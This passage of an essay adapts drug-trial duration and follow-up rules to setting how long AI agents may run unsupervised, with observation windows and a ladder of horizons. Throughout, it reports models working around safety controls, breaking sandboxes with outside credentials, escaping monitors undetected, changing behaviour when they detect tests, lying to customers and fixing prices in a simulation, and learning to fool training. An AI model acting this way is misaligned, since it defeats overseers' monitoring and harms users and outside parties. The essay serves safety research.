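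Some delays are too long for any practical window. The vulnerabilities in the large study of open-source projects lasted 1,501 days on average. To see 90% of such faults by waiting, a company would have to watch for about nine and a half years, and the wait would be almost the same however long the agent's run was. A clean record after two months is hardly evidence that the code has no such faults, so the company has to search for them directly.

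### When the harm is a total

When harm is cumulative, an owner who waits for a harmful event can see nothing until it is too late, with almost any observation window. If the agent makes its two hundred changes to the online shop evenly over thirty days, the checkout page slows by 0.067 seconds a day and reaches the two-second limit on day 30. An owner who watched for 29 days would see no failed payments.

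The slowdown itself is visible much earlier. Suppose the owner times the page once a day, and ordinary variation in traffic shifts each reading by about 0.1 seconds. After five days, the estimated trend is about twice its standard error, which could still be chance. After ten days it is six times its standard error. The owner can then estimate the time left as

(limit − present level) / daily increase,

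which gives 20 more days, or between 15 and 30 once the uncertainty in the trend is included. Two thirds of the margin is still there, and no customer has lost a payment.

For this kind of harm, the owner has to decide how often to measure, and the interval should be much shorter than the time left. The measurements also have to continue from one run to the next. If the first agent leaves the page 1.9 seconds slower, about ten harmless changes by a second agent are enough to break it. If the window restarted with each run, the second agent would appear to have caused all the harm.

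The calculation assumes a steady increase. Some totals do more damage per unit as they grow, as the cumulative dose of doxorubicin does to the heart, so the warning level should be well below the point where trouble is expected. Choosing what to measure is harder, because the owner has to guess in advance which quantity will matter. Page speed, cost, storage and the number of active access keys are obvious candidates, but the owner will get no warning from a total that nobody thought to measure.

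### How drug regulators set durations

Drug regulators have separate rules for how long a test exposure should last and how long to keep watching afterwards. Both kinds of rule are useful for testing agents, and they are easy to confuse.

The first kind of rule appears in EMA's *ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies* (2009), a standard that the European Union, Japan and the United States share. Before people take a drug for a given time, two species of mammal, one of them not a rodent, should receive it for at least as long, up to a cap:

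| Longest planned human trial | Study in rodents | Study in the other species |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2 weeks to 6 months | As long as the trial | As long as the trial |
| Over 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |

The guideline has exceptions. The European Union accepts a six-month study in the second species. If a drug has shown a significant benefit, doctors may in some cases continue a trial for longer than the animal studies lasted.

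The equivalent rule for agents would require ten-day test runs on a closed copy of a company's software before ten days of real work. The tests would reveal problems that only begin on day 8, but they would do little about the billing fault, which an agent could introduce in a ten-minute run.

The cap is partly a compromise. *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals*, from Japan's drug regulator (PMDA), records that in a number of cases, animals showed effects by 12 months that had not appeared by 6. The regulators concluded that a nine-month study would or could have detected these effects, but they could not agree on whether the effects mattered for patients. They had pairs of shorter and longer studies to compare, evidence that a company lacks if it has never followed an agent's run for longer than its usual window.

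Gene therapy, which often makes permanent changes to a patient's cells, is the best model for monitoring after treatment. FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020) bases the length of follow-up mainly on whether the product stays in the body. It recommends 15 years for vectors (the carriers that deliver a gene) that insert themselves into the patient's DNA, and up to 15 years for gene editing and for viruses that can lie dormant and reactivate. It recommends up to five years for AAV, a carrier that can keep a gene active for a long time without inserting it. Follow-up may be unnecessary if a product doesn't persist and the risk of delayed harm is low.

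The concern about late harm is based on experience, because patients in more than one gene therapy trial developed leukaemia after receiving cells modified with an early type of vector that inserts itself into the cell's DNA. The vector can land beside a cancer-promoting gene and switch that gene on, and it stays in the DNA for as long as the cell and its descendants live.

These durations don't depend on how long the treatment takes. A patient who receives one infusion in an afternoon may need 15 years of follow-up. The window formula gives the same result when H is close to zero and m is very large. The closest equivalent for an agent's run is what it leaves behind. If an agent reads a set of files and writes a summary that nobody keeps, a short window is enough. If it rewrites the billing code, the owner should watch for as long as that code is in use. When nobody knows whether a gene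 therapy persists, FDA recommends either testing for persistence or assuming it, and a company could treat an agent's unexplained leftovers in the same way.

Observation can also reasonably stop once the possible source of harm no longer persists. The FDA allows a sponsor to propose shorter follow-up if tests no longer detect the vector. Likewise, a company could stop observing the billing code once another program has replaced it and the company has checked the invoices the old code produced.

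The agency keeps long follow-up manageable by asking for less as time passes. Patients have a yearly physical examination for the first five years, and after that a yearly phone call or questionnaire can be enough. Similarly, a company might have an engineer review a run's effects closely for two months, then rely on automatic checks for the next ten. FDA also asks for a record of the patient's health before treatment and considers how often the same illnesses occur without it. Without a similar baseline, a company that sees three outages in the year after a run can't tell whether the agent caused any of them.

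FDA's advice on gene therapy vectors that insert themselves into a patient's DNA is also an example of measuring a total before it does harm. Doctors test for the vector's DNA at least every six months for five years and then yearly for the next ten, stopping earlier if they can no longer find it. If at least 1% of the cells in a sample carry it, they check where in the genome it was inserted. If one family of cells has become dominant, they repeat the analysis within three months, and if that family persists or keeps growing, they monitor the patient closely for cancer. A growing family of cells may never become an illness, but doctors track its size because waiting for a tumour would give them much less time to act.

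The guidance is a recommendation, and sponsors may propose another approach. Its durations suit diseases that develop slowly in people, so a company should use the reasoning but not the 15-year duration.

### No equivalent rule for AI agents

No AI developer, evaluator or regulator appears to have a rule that bases the length of a safety test, or of the monitoring after it, on how long an agent will be allowed to run. The closest is OpenAI's view that tests should match the length of runs in real use. This resembles the rule for animal studies, but it specifies no durations and does not cover the time after a run ends.

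METR's measurements of ability show how short a normal test is. For each model, METR starts six separate runs of every task, about a thousand runs in total, and limits the time and the amount of text the model may produce in each. The runs could in theory all finish in about a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated. The tasks run in test environments, so the code has no later users who depend on it or could report a fault. That is reasonable for a measure of ability, but a company can't use the result as evidence about harm that appears later.

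### Longer tasks and frequent releases

Agents' abilities are growing quickly enough that companies will want to grant them longer horizons. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, in Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives for the original chart.

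The exact horizon figures are uncertain. In January, METR increased the number of tasks in its set that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), which is still few for measuring the strongest models. A month later, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Most of the human times in the November update are estimates. Models also did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough to use, although Opus 5.5 came close.

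The figures are far lower for everyday work. In October, agents at OpenAI completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI estimate includes Naam's own adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, but that adjustment is much too small to explain the gap.

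Both sets of figures are in human working time, so they need to be converted to the agent's running time before they go into the window formula. An agent that works four times as fast as a person would finish a 40-hour task in ten hours. With an average onset delay of 20 days, the window for that run is 46 days, more than a hundred times the length of the run. Doubling the agent's speed would barely change the window.

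A longer granted horizon extends the observation window more if delays grow with the length of the run. Suppose a company starts with one-day runs and doubles their length every 3.6 months, matching METR's trend. Runs would last about ten days after one year and 102 days after two. With a fixed delay of 20 days, the window would grow from 47 days to 51 after one year and 115 after two. If the delay were always twice the length of the run, the window would grow from 5 days to about 50 and then about 520.

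Even the shorter of these windows is hard to fit between model releases. According to Cotra, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 overtook the previous leader on METR's chart, the two-month-old GPT-5.2. If a company replaces its model every 76 days, about the gap between those Opus releases, and starts one ten-day run each day, only the runs from the first 25 days, about a third of the total, complete a 51-day window before the next model arrives, and runs of more than 50 days never do.

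The delay again matters more than the horizon. If the delay averages more than about 33 days, the owner will see fewer than 90% of the harms from even a one-day run within those 76 days. The billing fault, with its 37-day delay, would appear within that period only if the agent made the change in the first half.

A company can keep an old model until the follow-up is complete, but waiting costs money. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. The new model also scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work for less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's results. A company that had started a ten-day run with the older model on 1 November, with a 51-day window, would not complete its follow-up until 22 December, five weeks after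 the better and cheaper model launched. Evaluators also have trouble keeping up. In May, METR's list of recent models without a measured time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

The observation window for an agent's changes should stay open after the model is replaced, because the code it wrote is still in use. The results are also of some use for the next model. How often an agent causes harm depends heavily on the model, so an old rate may be badly wrong for a new one. But the onset delay depends largely on the company's own systems and schedules, such as when the quarter closes and when keys expire, and those stay the same when the model changes. FDA similarly accepts experience with related gene therapies as evidence about delayed risk, but warns that it may not apply to novel products.

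A company could therefore reuse its estimate of m for the next model and restart the count of harms. Reusing the discovery delay is riskier, because the document-editing experiments suggest that people may take longer to notice a better model's mistakes.

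## Can the horizon be extended before follow-up is complete?

A company can reasonably let its agents run for longer before it knows how earlier runs turned out, as long as any harm that has yet to appear would be mild or easy to undo. If the harm could be severe and fall on outsiders, a few dozen runs with incomplete follow-up are far too little evidence to justify longer runs.

No published proposal appears to use a time-to-event design to decide how long an AI agent may work alone. The ladder below sketches how such a design might work.

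### A ladder of granted horizons

Suppose a company lets its agents run for one hour at first, then eight hours, three days, two weeks and two months. The company can set these limits freely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. Most agents would start near the low end of this range. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

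The company should keep permissions the same on every rung, because an agent may be more dangerous in eight hours with permission to make payments than in two weeks without it. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that started work by itself once its user had been away for 30 minutes. Overnight it could inspect files, write reports, build tools and make reversible changes to the local machine, but its policy prohibited payments, publishing and destructive changes. A clean record from such nights would support longer sessions under the same policy, but it would not be evidence about an agent that can spend money.

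A run counts as a patient only if the agent uses the time it is allowed. A run that was allowed three days but stopped after two hours is grouped with the two-hour runs. The Dutch lung cancer trial of olaparib had a similar rule for patients who took too little of the drug.

The DLT is a harm serious enough to count against a longer horizon, such as lost customer data or a break-in to another company's system. The company has to define it before the first run. Near misses are more common, and it is hard to decide whether to count them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls, or started other agents with permission checks off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the cases were independent, a run with 5,000 completions would have a 39% chance of containing at least one. A company that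 counted every such case as a DLT might never get past the lower rungs, so it would be better to track them separately as a warning.

The table uses the stricter rule and assumes an average onset delay of 20 days, so the window is the length of the run plus 46 days.

| Granted horizon | Increase from the rung below | Observation window | Half the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | — | 46 days | 23 days |
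| 8 hours | 8 times | 46 days | 23 days |
| 3 days | 9 times | 49 days | 25 days |
| 2 weeks | 4.7 times | 60 days | 30 days |
| 2 months | 4.3 times | 106 days | 53 days |

If the company starts all the runs on a rung at once and waits for complete follow-up each time, it will reach the two-month rung in about 200 days. If it moves up halfway through each window, it will get there in about 100 days.

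Under linear weights, as in TITE-CRM, a run that has caused no harm halfway through its follow-up window counts as half a run. If an agent prepares its changes for two weeks and releases them all on the last day, the company should give the run no weight before the release, because nothing has happened yet that could hurt anyone.

The last part is the pause rule. *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) lets the dose rise by only one level at a time and ends the trial if no dose meets its safety criterion. Both rules would work for agents. As in the CHARIOT trial, the company could also follow its first three runs for the whole window before any increase. Even if all three were harmless, the rate of harm could still be as high as 63%. But following them would probably reveal a fault that almost every run introduces.

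After a serious harm, the company should stop starting runs on that rung and move to the next lower one. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories that AI systems operate, similarly lowers a system's level of autonomy automatically after an incident and lets it rise again only after people have found the cause and checked the correction. A late harm from an eight-hour run should also count against the three-day runs that have started since.

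The company also needs a way to stop runs already in progress. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls for a tested halt that people can use before the consequences unfold, with drills to measure how long stopping takes. Some harms, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, happen too fast for any halt to prevent.

### Sixty runs and no harm

Now suppose the company has started 60 three-day runs on the same day. Half of the 49-day window has passed, and nobody has found any harm. If each run causes a harm within the window with probability p, and each has a follow-up weight w, the chance of seeing no harm so far is (1 − wp)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

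p = (1 − 0.05^(1/60)) / w = 4.9% / w.

The last column of the table shows how many harms would still be to come, on average, if the true rate were at the upper bound.

| When harms appear within the window | Weight of each run | Upper bound on the harm rate | Harms still on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time, with all 60 runs fully followed | 1 | 5% | 0 |
| Mostly early (delays average 20 days) | 0.75 | 6.5% | 1 |
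| Evenly (linear weights) | 0.5 | 10% | 3 |
| Mostly late (squared weights) | 0.25 | 19% | 9 |
| Only in the second half | 0 | No bound | Up to 60 |

The company has the same clean record in each of the last four rows. Sixty runs without a harm can't show which row applies, because only harms give information about delays, so the company has to rely on earlier incidents or on what it knows about its systems. The last row is realistic for some faults, such as the one in the billing code, which had an onset delay of 37 days.

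These bounds also assume that people notice every harm that has occurred. If they notice only half, the effective weight halves, and the bound under linear weights rises from 10% to 19%. Missing half would not be surprising. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. In its review of cheating by models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the number of detected attempts as a lower bound, since its monitor may have missed some. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests checking the reviewers too, because an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not really reviewing it.

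### The closest existing proposals

Several published proposals let an agent earn more freedom, but none gives more weight to runs that have been followed up for longer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends "graduated autonomy", in which developers relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. *Safe-SDL* typically asks for hundreds of successful operations without an incident. About 300 would put the upper bound on the harm rate at 1%, but only if every harm appears before the operation ends.

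*Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives a formula for the longest expected time a system can work without a person. The limit is roughly the margin between current performance and the lowest acceptable level, divided by the speed at which performance drifts down. If the margin were 10 points and performance fell by half a point a day, the limit would be 20 days. The formula suits gradual decline but not sudden failures like the billing program's, which would show no drift until the day it overcharged 600 customers.

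*How might we safely pass the buck to AI* comes closest to proposing that the horizon be extended in steps. An AI would simulate a top researcher working for three months and build a simulator of six months' work, which would lead to simulators of 12 and then 24 months' work. The small steps are meant to keep the AI from ever facing a very unfamiliar situation. The plan doesn't include a waiting period between steps to see what the last one caused.

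Clinical Leader (2026) describes a proposal by You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues to adapt the four phases of clinical research to AI in health systems. The phases concern how hospitals introduce a tool rather than how long an agent runs.

### Copies of one model fail together

The calculation treats the 60 runs as independent, like 60 patients, but the runs share a model and often a harness and a codebase. Suppose the 60 runs form 12 groups of five, each group works on the same software, and a fault affects either all five runs in a group or none. The company then has 12 independent observations. Even with complete follow-up, the upper bound is 22% instead of 5%. With half the follow-up and linear weights, it is 44%.

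Shared faults also make extreme outcomes more likely. At a harm rate of 5%, 60 independent runs cause three harms on average, and the chance of more than ten is below one in a thousand. If a shared fault means that either all 60 runs cause harm or none do, the average is still three, but the chance of 60 harms is 5%.

The company can reduce this problem by spreading the runs over different software and kinds of work, though the runs would still share a model. One advantage of shared faults is that a company that finds one can search the records of every other run for it, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face break-in. When a patient falls ill, doctors can examine others who took the same drug, but they have no complete record of what it did in each body.

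That search is less reliable if the monitor shares the agent's weaknesses. AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In one simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, and 51% when it also received the agent's full written reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the increase or give the number of records compared, so it is unclear whether the models' similarity was the cause. A monitor from another developer would still be a sensible precaution.

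### How much harm is acceptable?

Cancer trials often accept a 20% to 30% rate of dose-limiting toxicity. With a target of 25%, 60 runs that were each halfway through follow-up with no harm seen would support a longer horizon under either linear or squared weights. But patients in those trials are seriously ill, have agreed to the risk and may benefit from the drug, whereas a person whose medical records an agent leaks has not agreed to the risk and gets nothing in return.

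If the company will accept a severe harm in no more than one run in a thousand, it needs about 3,000 fully followed runs with no severe harm. If each run has been followed for only half the follow-up period, it needs about 6,000 runs under linear weights or 12,000 under squared weights. For the top rung, 3,000 runs would add up to almost 500 years of agent work.

One reply is that different harms can have different limits. A 20% chance that a run wastes a day or breaks an internal test may be acceptable, and 60 partly followed runs are enough to check that limit. For leaks and wrongful payments, the company could remove the permissions that make them possible or require a person's approval. This is good advice, but the objection still holds for severe harm, because the company would be relying on its restrictions and the ladder would add very little.

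### New models during follow-up

Unlike a drug, whose formula stays fixed until the trial ends, an AI model may be replaced before follow-up is complete. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026), with gaps of 84 and 69 days. A company would need longer than either gap to work up to the longest horizon, even if it extended the horizon halfway through each follow-up window.

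Rates of misconduct can change greatly between model versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

An update can also make things worse. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Yet in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, the newer model produced about half as many serious warnings. A company that had seen only one of these results could not have predicted the direction of the other.

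Evidence may come from a version that nobody outside the developer will use. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

After an update, the company could still use its old records by counting each fully followed run of the old model as a quarter of a run. Sixty of them would add 15 to the 30 effective runs from the new model, and the upper bound would fall from 10% to 6.5%. The quarter is a guess, and nobody can check it until the new model has its own long record. Anthropic faces a similar problem when it presents its assessment of alignment risk as a list of changes from the last one. thezvi mostly accepts this approach but fears that people could dismiss one small change after another and keep relying on an argument whose basis is gone. Repeating the discount at each update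 would limit that danger, because after three updates the original 60 runs would count as about one.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows an agent's authority to shrink, stay the same or grow after a change, depending on the evidence. The agent can ask for more authority, but it can't decide whether the evidence is sufficient or raise its own limit. A simpler rule would be to go down one rung with each new model.

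### Agents that detect a test

Unlike a drug in a trial, a model can suspect that it is being tested and adjust its behavior, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in work by AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

Anthropic has also looked for signs that this awareness affects its models' behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state examined transcripts from behavioural tests, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much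 the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, the 43% can't be used to correct a measured harm rate.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If serious harms fell by the same factor as Fable 5.2's shortcuts during tests, 60 fully followed test runs with no harm would be compatible with a rate as high as 24% in real use, instead of 5%.

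An agent may also wrongly think it is in a test and do damage that it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic suspects that when its models broke into real systems earlier in the year, they had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and kept believing they were in a simulation.

The best reply is that runs on the ladder can be real work, which leaves the agent no test to detect. Exame describes an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation during 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but during only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined. Those figures would not include any suspicion the models did not write down. Using real work also exposes customers to harm from the start, so the company has to choose between safer runs that may mislead it and more informative runs that may hurt someone. On the lowest rungs, where runs are short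 and permissions narrow, real work is probably the better choice.

### What companies can do that doctors can't

Staged extension is weaker for agents than for drugs because of shared faults, a low tolerance for harm, frequent updates and evaluation awareness. It can be safer in other respects, because companies can inspect and undo much of what an agent has done.

A company with good logs can restore a copy of its system and repeat a run from the moment before a harm, whereas doctors can't give the same patient the first dose again. If the harmful action had a 5% chance of recurring in each replay, 60 replays would have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. OpenAI used replays to test its new safeguards, but warns that a replay may differ from the original run because of randomness and imperfections in the restored environment.

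Logs help only if a person or monitor recognises the harm in them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that several properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives figures for the weakest simulated sandbox, where a monitor saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all trials, so about 16% of trials ended in an undetected escape. The model tested was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions.

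The ability to reverse changes is a bigger advantage. A company can restore yesterday's code, whereas a doctor can't remove a dose the body has absorbed. Developers can sometimes reverse changes to the model itself. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of learning to fool its training process. But restoring a system doesn't reverse its effects outside that system. Removing the faulty billing code, for example, would not return the customers' money. Wang and colleagues list this gap as a separate kind of harm. Staged extension can therefore be safer than a drug trial when an agent edits code on an isolated system with good backups, and riskier when the agent sends messages or moves money.

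Companies can also withdraw access from every copy of an agent within minutes, while a long-acting drug keeps working after the last dose. Withdrawal prevents new actions but does not remove the results of earlier ones, such as faulty code or access keys the agent gave to others.

Software can run faster than real time, and this is the difference that helps most with late harm. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a year of running a vending-machine business. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* describes how Opus 4.6 earned record profits there partly by lying and fixing prices. In one case it promised a customer a refund and then debated whether to pay the $3.50. Nobody had to wait a year to see this, but a newer model might recognise the simulation and behave better there.

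A company can avoid that problem by simulating only the aftermath of the agent's work. The agent does three days of real work and stops. The company then copies the system, moves the copy's clock forward seven weeks and feeds it realistic orders, so the quarter closes and the access keys expire. Evaluation awareness matters much less here, because ordinary billing code runs the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. If the simulation reveals half the harms that have not yet appeared, the weight of a half-followed run rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the upper bound for the 60 runs falls from 10% to 6.5%.

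The company can estimate what share of late harms the simulation reveals by planting known faults in the copy and counting how many are revealed. If 10 of 20 are, the 95% interval for the share is 27% to 73%, and the upper bound on the harm rate lies between about 5.6% and 7.7%. The planted faults would have to resemble the ones agents introduce, including those that depend on how customers and attackers behave.
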